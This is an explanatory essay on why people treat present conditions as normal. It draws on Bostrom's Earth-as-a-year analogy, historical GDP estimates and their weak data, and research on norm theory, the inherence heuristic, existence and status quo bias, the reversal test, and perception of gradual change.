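# Why the present seems normal: the psychology of static-world intuitions and the underestimation of long-run change

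## What it means to take the present as normal

Static-world intuition is the tendency to treat present conditions as the normal state of the world and to expect them to last. Psychologists have studied parts of it separately, in work on perception, memory, forecasting and moral judgement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom summed it up in a 2015 TED talk, when he asked the audience to look at the modern human condition and said, "This is the normal way for things to be." He was joking, and Amara's transcript, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, marks laughter just before the line. He spent the next minute arguing that humans are recent arrivals on the planet and that their present condition is an "anomaly" in need of a cause.

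He says the immediate cause is technology. He attributes technology in turn to some fairly small changes that set the human brain apart from an ape's, then turns to machine superintelligence, which would be another change in what does the thinking. The talk is about AI, but it opens with a claim about history and a claim about psychology, which a reader can check separately.

### A year-long Earth

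Bostrom asked his audience to imagine that the Earth came into being one year ago. On that scale, he said, the human species is 10 minutes old and the industrial era began two seconds ago. The Earth is about 4.54 billion years old, so one second on this scale stands for about 144 years and one minute for about 8,600. If the industrial era began some 250 years ago, it has lasted 1.7 seconds, which rounds to Bostrom's figure. But his 10 minutes for the human species is only 86,000 years, while estimates for *Homo sapiens* now commonly run to 300,000 years, or about 35 minutes.

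His figure probably comes from an older estimate of when humans originated. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, uses the same clock and gives the species "less than 12 minutes", based on an origin 100,000 years ago. Earlier in the essay he gives its age as 200,000 years, which would be 23 minutes. The error makes humans look three and a half times newer than they are, but it doesn't affect the argument, since 35 minutes is still less than 0.01 per cent of a year.

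Much of the effect comes from using the age of the Earth as the scale. If the year instead represents our species' 300,000 years, farming, which is about 10,000 years old, begins around 19 December, and the industrial era begins late in the afternoon of 31 December. The industrial era is three 80-year lifetimes long, so it hardly seems recent on the scale of a human life.

### The curve of world output

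Bostrom also showed a graph of world GDP (gross domestic product, the value of everything produced in a year) over the last 10,000 years, and called it "a curious shape for a normal condition." He had printed such a graph the year before in *Superintelligence* (2014). That graph plots GDP in trillions of dollars on a linear axis. The line stays along the bottom for thousands of years, then turns upward almost at a right angle, and its rise is visible only in about the last hundred years.

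Nobody measured output for nearly all of that time. Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It* notes that ancient Rome, for example, had no bureau of statistics. Economists estimate early output by multiplying estimates of population and income per head. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C*, took his populations from an earlier compilation by the economist Michael Kremer. His income figures came from Angus Maddison, a historian of economic growth, but they began in 1820. De Long noticed that between then and the Second World War, the world's population grew faster when income per head was higher, with an extra percentage point of annual population growth corresponding to about $1,165 more income per head. He assumed that the same relation held before 1820 and used early population growth to estimate early incomes. This makes sense if people lived near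 subsistence and used any surplus to raise more children, but otherwise the early incomes are wrong.

Estimates of long-run growth depend heavily on choices of this sort. For the year 1, De Long's preferred series puts world output at 18.5 billion dollars (in 1990 prices), while an alternative series puts it at 68.7 billion. The gap arises because, in his preferred series, De Long multiplied the growth since 1800 by four, "somewhat arbitrarily", after estimating that about three-quarters of today's spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800.

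The population estimates are hardly more reliable. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, reviewed the main data sets and found their quality "surprisingly poor". HYDE, the database Newberry prefers, reports a margin of error of 1% for the year 2000, 10% for 1800, 75% for the year 1 and 95% for 10,000 BC. De Long's table puts the population in 10,000 BC at 4 million. With a margin of 95%, the true number could be anywhere from 200,000 to nearly 8 million.

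Most of the published estimates agree with each other, but De Long notes that this does not make them correct. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, traces much of the agreement to economists' reliance on one book, the *Atlas of World Population History*, which McEvedy and Jones published in 1978. Its figures for most countries before 1500 are "little more than guesses". McEvedy and Jones defended their world total for the year 1 partly on the ground that it fitted the expected exponential curve, so finding such a curve in their numbers is not independent evidence for it. Kremer drew mainly on the same book, so De Long's output curve rests on it too, and Maddison used it extensively for the years before 1500. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run*, a series updated in July 2026, starts from World Bank figures for 1990 and works backwards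 to the year 1 using the growth rates in Maddison's data.

The graph keeps its shape despite all this. On a graph 10 centimetres tall, drawn from De Long's series without the factor of four, output in the year 1 is about a fifth of a millimetre above the axis, and output in 1800 is less than two millimetres above it. If the figure for the year 1 were five times too low, the corrected line would still be under a millimetre high. But for the same reason, the graph is useless for showing what happened before 1800. In that series, output grew more than 40-fold between 8000 BC and the year 1, and this growth is invisible on a linear axis.

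By itself, the bend in the curve is also weak evidence that the present is special. Anything that grows by a fixed percentage for long enough looks nearly flat on a graph and then steep, so whoever lives at the end of it will seem to live in extraordinary times. The growth rates are better evidence. If output had grown at one steady rate from 8000 BC to 2000, the last doubling would have taken almost 700 years, but in De Long's figures it took a little over 20. Errors as large as those Newberry and Guinnane describe could not explain that gap, although economists disagree about whether growth sped up in a few jumps or continuously.

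### Four meanings of "taking the present as normal"

The present is unusual, at least compared with the last 10,000 years, but it is less clear what people are supposed to get wrong about it. Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* of "the extraordinary condition we now take to be ordinary". Taking it to be ordinary could mean at least four things.

Someone might fail to notice change while it happens, yet remember how things were before and correctly expect more change. A father who sees his daughter every day does not notice her growing, while her grandmother, who visits twice a year, does. But he has a pencil mark on the door frame to show how tall she was last spring, and he buys her winter coat a size too big because he expects her to keep growing.

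Forgetting the past is different from failing to notice change or failing to expect more of it. A woman walks past a building site for a year, complains about the noise, and watches the flats go up. Some time later she expects the plot next door to be redeveloped too, but she cannot say what used to stand where the flats are now.

A couple who budget for next year using this year's electricity price are predicting that the price won't change. They may have noticed every past increase, remember exactly what they paid three years ago, and think the current price is outrageous, but they use it because they have no better number.

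A person can also think that what exists is right because it exists. Someone who believes that a working week should be five days long may know that his great-grandfather worked six days and may expect his grandchildren to work four, but he will think his grandchildren lazy for it.

These often go together, and one may well lead to another. The woman who has forgotten the old street might underrate how much streets change, and so forecast too little change. But that causal link needs its own evidence. People who miss a slow change in a picture during an experiment will not necessarily forecast the economy badly. Popular terms tend to blur these distinctions. The geographer Jared Diamond's "creeping normalcy", which Bostrom takes up in *The Future of Humanity*, covers both missing a slow trend among noisy ups and downs and accepting an outcome that people would have resisted had it come all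 at once, though a person could do either without the other.

### What would count as a mistake

A *baseline* is the state of affairs against which a person judges whether something has changed or is unusual. The father compares his daughter with how she was yesterday, while the grandmother compares her with how she was last summer. De Long's factor of four shows how much can depend on the baseline. He defends the adjustment by saying that he would be extremely unhappy to receive his present income if he could spend it only on things made before 1800. Newberry finds this misleading because a fair comparison would also replace De Long's memories with those of somebody who grew up around 1800. De Long is judging the goods of 1800 by a 1990s baseline, but a person born in 1780 had never known antibiotics and so could not miss them. Newberry's objection seems right about how content people felt,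 but it is less persuasive about how well off they were, because people still died for lack of antibiotics.

A *no-change forecast*, also called a persistence forecast, is the prediction that a quantity will stay at its latest value. The couple's budget contains one. Someone who says that things will carry on as they are might mean that the size of the world economy will stay the same, or that its growth rate will. If the growth rate stays the same, the economy will become much larger. Bostrom calculated in *The Future of Humanity* that at the pace of the previous half-century, the world would be seven times richer by 2050 and almost 50 times richer by 2100. His later calculation in *Superintelligence* gives 4.8 times and about 34 times.

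A forecaster who wants to know how fast things usually change needs a base rate, meaning how often or how fast something has happened before. The *reference class* is the set of past cases, or the stretch of history, that the base rate comes from. In De Long's series without the factor of four, output grew by about 0.1% a year on average over the 10,000 years to 2000, and by about 4% a year over the last 50 of them. Another 50 years of growth at 0.1% would add 5% to world output, while growth at 4% would multiply it by seven.

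A judgement about the past or present is wrong if it disagrees with a measured record, and a forecast is wrong if it disagrees with what happens. The father can check his guess about how much his daughter has grown since spring against the pencil mark, and the couple can check theirs when the bill arrives. A single miss is weak evidence of bias, because prices fluctuate, but repeated misses in the same direction do show bias. The record must also be accurate enough to test the judgement. Estimates of world output in the year 1 differ by a factor of almost four, so they can't show that someone has misjudged it.

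A feeling that things are normal is not yet a mistake by this test, because it doesn't specify what they are normal compared with or how long they should stay that way. Bostrom reports the economist Robert Heilbroner's thesis that through prehistory and most of history, people imagined the material future as changeless. This static-world intuition was a good forecast. At the average rate in De Long's figures for 8000 BC to the year 1, output would have risen by about 3% over a sixty-year life, with most of the gain going to feed a larger population. A later version of De Long's essay, on the site of the research group Equitable Growth, says that early innovation took two hundred years to bring about the relative change that now takes twelve months. A farmer on the Nile who expected his grandson to plough as he did was right, though he could not have predicted famines the same way. Bostrom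 adds that people could only have detected such slow change by comparing periods far apart in time, and that the records and excavations they needed did not exist until fairly recently.

The people in the hall in 2015 could accept every number on the clock, expect the next year to look much like the last one, and be mostly right. Bostrom argues against what he calls the static view, the idea that the human condition will stay close to its present level for good. He says it would be odd if humanity had just arrived at its final condition at a time when change is exceptionally rapid. This is a strong argument against a permanent halt, but it has much less force for any particular decade and hardly any for next year. He also does not rest the case for machine intelligence on the curve, since *Superintelligence* opens by saying that he does not place much weight on the pattern of past growth.

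Approval is harder to test, because there is no outcome to compare it with. Future events can't show that someone is wrong to think the five-day week is right, for example. But experimenters can look for inconsistency by checking whether people rate an arrangement more highly when told that it already exists, or that it is old, with all other details kept the same.

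## How people judge what is normal and why what exists seems right

People need a baseline to judge whether something is normal, but they seldom have one ready. In *Norm Theory*, Kahneman and Miller (1986) proposed that people construct one on the spot. An event reminds them of similar events, or makes them imagine how it could have gone differently, and they compare it with whatever came to mind. The event seems normal if most of what came to mind resembles it, and odd if something different comes to mind easily.

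Kahneman and Miller give the example of Ms. Z, who is 26, has a master's degree in geography and earns $33,000 a year. They thought most readers would judge her salary high or low without being asked, although few people know what young geographers earn. They and some of their friends admitted thinking of their own pay. A reader today will probably think Ms. Z is badly paid because they compare her salary with those of the 2020s, though nothing in the example indicates that she lives now.

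### What comes to mind sets the norm

Suppose Ms. Z's salary reminds someone of four people who earn $50,000, two who earn $40,000 and one who earns $33,000, all equally easy to recall. Kahneman and Miller measure how normal each salary is by dividing the number of people recalled who earn it by the number recalled for the most common salary. That gives $50,000 a normality of 1, $40,000 a half and $33,000 a quarter. If three more people who earn $33,000 then come to mind, the normality of that salary rises to 1 and the other two stay the same. Probabilities would change differently because they have to add up to 100%. The first seven people would give the three salaries probabilities of 57%, 29% and 14%, and adding the other three people would lower the probability of $50,000 to 40%.

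How normal an event seems can therefore differ from how likely it is. People may be more surprised when a tennis favourite loses the first set than when a favourite loses the first set but wins the match, though the second can't be more likely. The longer description makes people think of whole matches, which favourites often win.

Kahneman and Miller also distinguish being unsurprised by something from having expected it. An onlooker who sees one diner taste the soup and wince isn't surprised when a second diner tastes it and stifles a cry. She need not have predicted the cry; it may just have reminded her of the wince. Similarly, someone who finds the modern world unremarkable may not have formed any view about how long it will last.

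Recent and frequent experiences come to mind more easily than old and rare ones, and people find it hard to ignore them when asked to. Kahneman and Miller cite a 1956 experiment by the psychologist Allen Parducci in which subjects judged a series of items. The subjects adjusted their judgements quickly when told that more extreme items were coming, but hardly at all when told that the range would shrink. If this carries over to history, a person who tries to judge a medieval harvest by medieval standards will have trouble ignoring modern harvests.

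When people imagine how an event could have gone differently, they also tend to replace something unusual with something normal. In an earlier experiment that Kahneman ran with Amos Tversky, participants read about a Mr. Jones, who was killed when a drugged teenager drove a truck through a red light. In one version, Jones had left work at his usual time but taken an unusual route along the shore. In the other, he had taken his usual route but left early. The participants then completed the family's thought "If only...". Changing either the time or the route would have saved Jones, but over 80% of the answers that mentioned time or route changed whichever had been unusual that day back to normal.

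The same asymmetry affects regret. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) reports two preregistered studies with 684 people that repeated three classic experiments. They again found that people associate more regret with a bad outcome when it follows an exception than when it follows routine. People question the departure from routine rather than the routine itself. An arrangement that has been in place all their lives is extremely routine, so norm theory implies that they will seldom think of alternatives to it.

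### Average, ideal and normal

"Normal" also carries approval. Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, asked 92 people online about 20 everyday quantities, such as the number of hours of television a person watches in a day. They split the participants at random into three groups. One group guessed the average amount, another gave the ideal amount, and the rest said what a normal amount would be. Since each person answered only one kind of question, nobody could place "normal" between the other two on purpose. These are some of the mean answers:

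| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television per day | 4.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Lies told per week | 24.3 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| Hours of exercise per week | 5.4 | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| Students who cheat on an exam (%) | 34.6 | 3.5 | 16.0 |
| Minutes a doctor runs late | 17.8 | 4.0 | 18.5 |
| Books read per year | 10.1 | 26.2 | 9.9 |

The amount people considered normal fell between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities, while Bear and Knobe would have expected this for a third of them by chance. The exceptions included books and how late doctors run, for which people gave four minutes as ideal and 18 minutes as normal. Bear and Knobe picked quantities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ, so the list isn't a fair sample of everyday life.

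The average had more influence than the ideal. Guessed averages alone accounted for 93% of the variation in the normal amounts, and adding the ideals raised this to 96%. The 93% is less impressive than it sounds, because the items ranged from computer crashes per month to calories per day, and any sensible guesses would reflect differences that large. When Bear and Knobe asked another 101 people whether given amounts were large or small, the ideal had a much weaker effect.

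None of this shows that ideals cause the shift, so Bear and Knobe invented a hunting tool called a "stagnar". They showed people 100 stagnars of different lengths for one second each, with a grade from A to F for how well each one worked for hunting. They varied the average length and the length that earned an A. Some participants then adjusted the length of a stagnar until it looked normal, and they made it longer if the best stagnars had been long. Others adjusted it until it looked average, and the ideal had a small effect in the opposite direction. The people in the "normal" group had therefore not simply misjudged the average.

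In those experiments, people called something more normal if they thought it good. Explaining static-world intuition also requires the reverse effect, in which people come to think something good, or at least acceptable, because it is common. Bear and Knobe argue for this effect in a Gulf News essay, *Caught in the normalisation trap*, where they warn that when a president keeps doing outlandish things, people will come to see them as more normal and hence less bad. This extension is plausible, but the experiments measured judgements of what is normal and did not test whether repetition makes a bad act seem better.

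Knobe (2022), in *The Average Isn't Normal*, suggests that the statistical average is what needs explaining. If people ordinarily think in terms of a value-laden "normal", it is surprising that scientists use averages so much. He looks for the reason in how science changed during the nineteenth century.

### Possibilities that never come up

Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) reviewed research across the cognitive sciences in *How we know what not to think* and concluded that the actions people consider by default are both likely to occur and generally valuable. They think this bias probably exists to help with decisions, since nobody could assess every physically possible action. For example, a man locked out of his flat thinks of ringing his sister or calling a locksmith. Breaking a window may occur to him later, but robbing a neighbour to pay for a hotel will probably never occur to him,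 though he could do it.

In *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, Phillips and Cushman (2017) asked people to judge whether various events could happen, sometimes in a hurry and sometimes after time to think. According to a summary on TheScienceBreaker, a site for short accounts of research, participants tended by default to treat immoral actions as impossible. The summary describes this error as often useful, because immoral and irrational actions are seldom good solutions.

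Together with norm theory, this suggests one reason the present might seem normal. A society without paid employment is neither a likely next step nor known to be valuable, so it may not come to mind when people think about work, and if no alternative comes to mind, paid employment will seem normal. But the research is about actions one person might take. Thinking about how a whole society could be arranged may work differently, particularly for people who have read history or novels set in the future.

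### The inherence heuristic

A bad explanation can also make a familiar pattern look permanent. In *The inherence heuristic*, Cimpian and Salomon (2014) proposed that people use a mental shortcut, or heuristic, to explain patterns such as drinking orange juice at breakfast, relying mainly on the built-in features of the things involved.

The process begins when somebody notices that people drink orange juice in the morning and wonders why. They quickly search their memory for anything relevant, starting with what they are already thinking about, which is juice and breakfast. Memory holds mostly the stable features of such things. Juice smells fresh and contains vitamin C, and people are sleepy at breakfast. They then arrange these facts into a story, for instance that the smell of citrus helps people wake up. Nothing else came to mind that could contradict the story, and most people accept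 it without checking.

The better explanation for drinking orange juice at breakfast is that California growers had too many oranges. In the early 1900s the California Fruit Growers Exchange was looking for new ways to sell them, and its annual report for 1929 describes a magazine campaign that reached 28.5 million homes and featured "orange juice for breakfast". Most people have never heard of this, and those who have may still not recall it, because a glass of juice has no visible connection with an old advertising campaign. Cimpian and Salomon make the same point about pink clothes for girls. In 1890 the *Ladies' Home Journal* recommended "blue for girls and pink for boys", and a parent who once read that may still explain today's colours by saying that pink is delicate.

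If people think juice belongs at breakfast because of what juice is, they will find it hard to imagine a time when people drank something else. Cimpian and Salomon infer that patterns explained in this way seem stable and inevitable, which is the part of their account that matters most for static-world intuition. A historical explanation instead gives the pattern a starting date and makes it easier to see that things could have gone differently.

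The shortcut can produce correct explanations. People do wear heavy clothes in winter because winter is cold. People also rely on the shortcut more in some cases than in others. When four- and five-year-olds heard that one boy was good at an unfamiliar game called "gorp", they often said that he must have practised. When they heard that boys in general were good at it, they more often said that boys were smart. Children can also revise their explanations after learning new facts. A child who thinks that fire engines have to be red may give up the idea on learning that they are yellow in Hawaii.

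Cimpian and Salomon acknowledge that much of the evidence comes from studies that other researchers ran for other purposes. In one 1990 study, people read about a distant planet where one group of aliens tended to work in business and another in research and education. Participants inferred that the business group was more self-assured and the other group more intellectual. The setting makes this evidence useful because participants had no position to defend there, whereas on Earth, a wish to feel that society is fair could produce the same inference.

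Cimpian and a colleague asked American college students how much they agreed with statements such as "It seems right that black is the color associated with funerals". Students who agreed more were also more likely to think that "giraffe" was a particularly fitting name for the animal. One student said the double *f* captured the animal's height. The correlation was 0.31, so each tendency accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. The two tendencies therefore go together to some extent, but a single process need not produce both.

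In commentaries published with the article, several researchers disputed whether the process exists in the form described. Hampton (2014), in *The inherence heuristic is inherent in humans*, thought the idea too broad and warned that Cimpian and Salomon risked applying their own heuristic by explaining a wide range of findings through one built-in feature of the mind. Tara Dennehy argued that inherence is only one part of psychological essentialism, the already familiar tendency to believe that members of a category share a hidden essence. Rakoczy and Cacchione (2014) found the proposal promising for adults but less convincing about how such thinking develops in children and how it evolved. Another commentary cited research in Peru and Fiji, where children's views on what people inherit and what they learn didn't follow the expected pattern, as a reason to doubt that the heuristic is universal.

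Karen Bartsch and David Estes preferred an explanation based on what people want. They suggested that most people, if asked why girls wear pink, would say that girls like it. This could also explain why people are content with existing arrangements, since they would assume that things are probably fine if somebody wanted them that way.

Nick Braisby's objection has the most bearing on static-world intuition. He argued that a heuristic should be quick, simple and usually right, and that working out which features of lions explain their behaviour is none of these. People could instead treat a pattern as a brute fact, with no explanation beyond "that is the way things are". Gelman and Meyer (2014) similarly suggested that the inherence heuristic may rest on a more basic assumption that regularities in the environment are real features of the world. On either view, people could take breakfast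 juice for granted without having any theory about juice. This matters for correcting the mistake, because a history lesson that might change the mind of someone with a false explanation may seem like trivia to someone who never had an explanation.

### Preferring what exists

*Existence bias* is the tendency to judge something good or right because it exists. Scott Eidelman, Christian Crandall and Jennifer Pattershall named it in *The Existence Bias* (2009). In some of their experiments, students compared their university's requirements with a possible replacement. Cimpian and Salomon report that the students rated the current requirements as better, more right and closer to "the way things ought to be", even though the researchers had told them a change could bring benefits at negligible cost.

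Those students may have been reasonable, because a university presumably had reasons for its rules, so a rule's existence is some evidence that it works. This defence is less convincing for the paper's other experiments. People found a visual form more attractive when Eidelman, Crandall and Pattershall described it as more common, and a similar effect appeared in judgements of taste. In another experiment, people who imagined that an event would happen thought it more likely and then judged it more favourably.

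In *Longer Is Better* (2010), the same three psychologists then varied how long people believed something had existed. People preferred an existing university requirement more strongly when they believed it had been in place longer. They thought better of acupuncture when they read that it was older, with stated ages from 250 to 2,000 years. They also gave higher ratings to art, a scene from nature and a sample of food when they believed these had been around longer.

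Age is a reasonable guide in some of these cases. A treatment that has been used for 2,000 years probably doesn't kill most of the people who take it. But the date of a recipe affected people's ratings even when they had tasted the food, which is much better evidence of how it tastes. Eidelman and his colleagues concluded that people use time in existence as a shortcut for judging quality, and that sensible inference could not explain all their results.

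In *Status Quo Framing Increases Support for Torture* (2009), Crandall and Eidelman, with Linda Skitka and Scott Morgan, tested the idea on a harder moral question, the torture of suspects under questioning. They surveyed American adults, telling some that the practice was new and others that American forces had used it for more than 40 years. The second group supported it more. The result extends the effect beyond students and campus rules. But the same small group of researchers ran all these experiments, so independent replications would be valuable.

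### Choosing what one already has

*Status quo bias* is a preference for an option because it is the existing one, beyond what its merits or the costs of switching explain. It differs from existence bias in that it concerns choices rather than judgements of worth. The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named it in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), where they asked students to imagine a series of decisions. In one, the student has inherited money from a great-uncle and can invest it in shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Some students read that the inheritance was cash, while others read that the great-uncle had already invested much of it in one of the four, and that taxes and fees on any change would be insignificant.

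The options were the same in every version, so students who cared only about merits should have chosen each one equally often whether or not the great-uncle had picked it. But they generally chose an option more often when it was the existing one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found a similar pattern among Harvard staff. Newly hired employees joined the newer health insurance plans more often than colleagues who had arrived before those plans existed. The experiment is clearer evidence, because a long-standing employee may have a good reason not to switch plans, such as a doctor he wants to keep.

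Qinyu Xiao and colleagues repeated four of the imagined decisions with American participants in *Revisiting Status Quo Bias* (2021). They found strong support for the bias in three, including the one about an inheritance, and no substantial support in the fourth, about choosing the colour of a car. Perhaps people know what colours they like and rely less on a default, though this is a guess made after seeing the result.

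Several things could produce the bias. People may weigh what they would lose by switching more heavily than what they would gain. They may also want to justify an earlier choice, though this doesn't apply to someone who inherited shares and never chose them. The experiments on regret suggest another reason. If shares fall, a person who recently bought them will blame herself more than one who merely kept them, so people who fear regret have a motive to leave things alone.

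### The reversal test

It is often hard to tell whether someone who prefers the status quo is biased or right. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord (2006) offered a way to find out, using human intelligence as their main example.

A woman might think it would be bad to give everyone a drug that made them a little more intelligent. Bostrom and Ord would ask her whether it would be good to make everyone a little less intelligent. If she says that would also be bad, her answers imply that people now have about the right amount of intelligence. That would be a remarkable coincidence, given how many other levels are possible, so she needs to explain it. If she can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

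Someone who opposes raising human intelligence might have a good reason, because evolution could have balanced intelligence against its drawbacks. A larger brain needs more food, and a baby with a larger head is more dangerous to deliver. Bostrom and Ord answer that evolution struck any such balance under conditions that no longer hold, since many people now have plenty to eat and surgeons can perform caesarean sections. They add that evolution favours whatever leaves the most descendants, which may not be what makes lives go well. Their answer deals with food and childbirth, but not with drawbacks that nobody has thought of.

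She could say instead that any change is disruptive. Schools would have to rewrite their courses whether people became cleverer or duller, so she can reject both changes without believing that the present level is ideal. This explanation is legitimate, and for some questions it is decisive. A country that drives on the left, for example, may gain too little from switching to justify replacing its road signs. With intelligence, however, the disruption would fall mostly on one generation and the gains could continue for many, so the disruption would have to be very large to outweigh them.

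Someone might also object to a drug that raises intelligence because changing the brain could do harm that doctors discover too late. Bostrom and Ord designed the double reversal test partly to address such worries. Suppose a chemical gets into the water supply and will gradually lower everyone's intelligence by ten points. Nobody can remove it, but doctors have a treatment that permanently raises intelligence by ten points. Most people would accept the treatment, and everyone would stay as intelligent as before.

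Years later the chemical disappears by itself. The treatment still works, so people will now rise ten points above the old level unless they take a second treatment to cancel the first. If the woman thinks everyone should take the second treatment, she has been consistent and really does believe the old level was best. If she would rather let the rise happen, she apparently thinks the higher level is better, and it is hard to see why she opposed reaching it with a drug.

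The double test works well against the idea of an evolved balance, because someone who believes that an extra ten points has hidden harms should want the second treatment. It works less well against the other two replies. People may refuse the second treatment because it is a nuisance, so a fair version of the test has to make it free and painless. Also, by the time they decide, doctors have given the first treatment to everyone and watched the results for years. Someone could reasonably oppose an untried drug today and see no need to undo a familiar one later. The test is therefore better at exposing bias about how intelligent people should be than bias about whether to take a particular drug.

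### From approval to prediction

In several of these experiments, people's opinion of a thing depended on whether they believed it already existed or was old. This is good evidence that people's evaluations are biased, but considerably weaker evidence about what they expect to happen. For example, the students who kept the great-uncle's shares were not forecasting the share price.

In some experiments that link approval with expectation, expecting something leads people to approve of it, rather than the reverse. In *The Existence Bias*, people who had imagined an event thought it more likely and therefore liked it better. If this is common, some people will approve of the present because they expect it to last, and correcting their approval would not change that expectation.

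The inherence heuristic provides the clearest link between how people explain a pattern and what they predict, since people who think a pattern follows from the nature of things should expect it to continue. Belief in fixed species looks like a historical case, but the best experimental evidence comes from small children. Cimpian and Salomon describe a 1998 study in which the psychologist Charles Kalish told preschoolers about a boy who wanted to wear a dress and another who wanted to turn into a bird, and asked whether each boy would really do it. The three-and-a-half-year-olds often said no to both. Even when the first boy came from elsewhere and had never heard that boys don't wear dresses, the children often thought he wouldn't put one on.

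That is a false prediction about what one boy will do this afternoon, made by children who are still learning which rules people can break. It doesn't follow that adults who think juice belongs at breakfast will make bad forecasts about breakfast in 2075. The scale that Cimpian and his colleague gave to students measured whether customs seemed natural or right, not how long students expected them to last. A direct test would have adults explain several customs and predict which will survive, then check whether those who gave inherent explanations predicted more survivals than those who knew the history. To show that these predictions were also wrong, researchers would have to wait, or use past customs whose fate the participants didn't know.

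A preference for what exists can also make a forecast of no change more accurate. If most of Harvard's staff stay in their old health plans out of habit, a prediction that next year's enrolment will look like this year's will be roughly right. The same is true of graduation requirements and perhaps the five-day week, because these last as long as enough people keep choosing them. It doesn't apply to things that nobody chooses, such as the spread of a disease.

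## Why slow change is hard to see

The way vision works may partly explain why the father in the earlier example misses his daughter's growth. In several experiments, people saw moving things as slower, and changing things as more constant, than they really were. But these changes lasted seconds, so it is unclear whether the findings help explain how people misjudge change over decades.

### Assuming that things are still or slow

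Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, proposed that the speed a person sees is a compromise between a measurement of an image's speed, which always contains some random error, and a prior, meaning how likely each speed is before any measurement. In their model, the most likely speed is zero, and faster speeds are less likely.

If the noise and the prior both follow a bell curve, the best compromise for movement along a single line is:

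perceived speed = measured speed × prior variance ÷ (prior variance + noise variance)

The prior variance is how widely speeds usually vary around zero, and the noise variance is how far measurements stray from the true speed. Suppose the prior variance is 36 and a person measures a car as moving across her view at 10 degrees per second. On a clear day the noise variance might be 4, so she sees the car moving at 10 × 36/(36 + 4), or 9 degrees per second. In fog the noise variance might be 36, so the same measurement gives 10 × 36/(36 + 36), or 5 degrees per second.

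In an earlier experiment that Weiss and colleagues cite, people compared two moving striped patterns and consistently judged the fainter one to be slower. This may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog. The full model also explains odder illusions. When a thin rhombus moves sideways, people see its motion correctly if it is bold, but see it move diagonally if it is faint. The diagonal motion would be slower, and the edges of a faint rhombus give too little information to rule it out. A fat rhombus seems to move sideways whether it is bold or faint. Weiss and colleagues showed three people a range of faint rhombuses, and their model closely fitted the directions people reported. It has only one adjustable number, the ratio of the noise to the spread of the prior, and no value of that number would have produced the opposite pattern.

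The model fits some results only roughly, and Weiss and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for the prior. Stocker and Simoncelli (2006), in *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception*, later inferred the prior from people's judgements of speed, and the fitted model described every participant accurately. This supports the model as a description of what people see. To find out whether the prior is correct, researchers would have to measure how fast things usually move across people's view.

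Even in the fog, the woman sees the car moving. The prior makes things look slower than they are, but they look still only if the noise is overwhelming.

### The pull of the previous moment

*Serial dependence* is the pull of a present perception towards what a person saw moments before. Corbett, Fischer and Whitney (2011), in *Facilitating Stable Representations*, found an early sign of it by asking people to estimate the number of dots in brief displays. Repeated estimates of the same display were less independent when people made them closer together in time. Fischer and Whitney (2014), in *Serial dependence in visual perception*, asked people to reproduce the tilt of striped patches. Answers tended to lean towards the tilt of the previous patch, most strongly when the two tilts were fairly similar. Cicchini, Mikellidou and Burr (2024), in *Serial Dependence in Perception*, review later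 experiments that found the same effect in judgements of body size, smells and the attractiveness of faces.

Most of this research used random sequences of images. Manassi and Whitney (2022), in *Illusion of visual stability through active perceptual serial dependence*, instead made a 30-second film in which a face gradually aged. The last image then stayed on the screen for five seconds inside a blue border, and viewers typed in the person's age. Other people saw only the final face. Each group had about 45 people. Each participant did the task once and didn't know the question until the blue border appeared.

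People who saw the old face alone gave its age as 25.5 on average, while those who had watched the film gave 20.2. Manassi and Whitney also ran the film backwards, so that the face grew younger. People judged the young face to be 13 when they saw it alone and 18.4 after the film. In both cases the film moved the answer a little over 40% of the way back toward the age of the starting face. These films had flickering visual noise over the face, and without it the shift was 28%. The shift remained when there was a 15-second gap between the film and the final face.

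Manassi and Whitney tested a simpler explanation, that people guess towards middle values when unsure. *Two sources of bias explain errors in facial age estimation* (2018) found that people overestimate the age of young faces and underestimate that of old ones, and that the previous face also influences their estimates. Manassi and Whitney used a face from the middle of the film, which people judged to be 20.5 when they saw it alone. People judged it to be 19.1 after a film that started with the young face and 22.1 after one that started with the old face. A pull towards the middle can't explain this difference, because the face was already in the middle.

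In Manassi and Whitney's study, people who had watched the face age missed, on average, less than half of the change. They judged the face to be about 20 years old, while others judged the young face to be 13. Manassi and Whitney's description of the face as "misperceived as unchanging" therefore overstates their result.

### Missing a change in full view

People can also miss a gradual change entirely, even when they are looking for one. In *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) edited photographs so that an object appeared or disappeared, or something changed colour. One group watched each photograph turn slowly into its edited version over 12 seconds. A second group saw the original for about 11 seconds, a blank grey screen for a quarter of a second, and then the edited version. Both groups knew that something would change and had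 to click on it. A third group saw only one version and guessed what the researchers might have changed. In a preliminary test, nine people saw the photographs switch instantly, with no blank screen.

| Changes located (%) | Instant switch | Gradual change | With a blank screen | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object appears or disappears | 97 | 64 | 57 | 16 |
| Colour changes | 92 | 31 | 41 | 20 |

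People therefore saw the changes easily when they happened at once, but when they happened slowly, people missed about a third of the object changes and more than two-thirds of the colour changes. Some of the successes were probably lucky guesses. If people who saw nothing guessed as well as the guessing group, only about 14% of the gradual colour changes were seen. Within each experiment, people were no better at finding changes that covered a larger part of the picture.

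People were worse at spotting colour changes when they watched them happen than when a blank screen hid them. Simons and colleagues suggest that people who are watching trust any visible change to catch their attention, so they don't try to memorise the picture, while those who expect a blank screen know they will have to remember it. One woman in a pilot study worked this out for herself, so she studied the picture at the start and then closed her eyes until the end.

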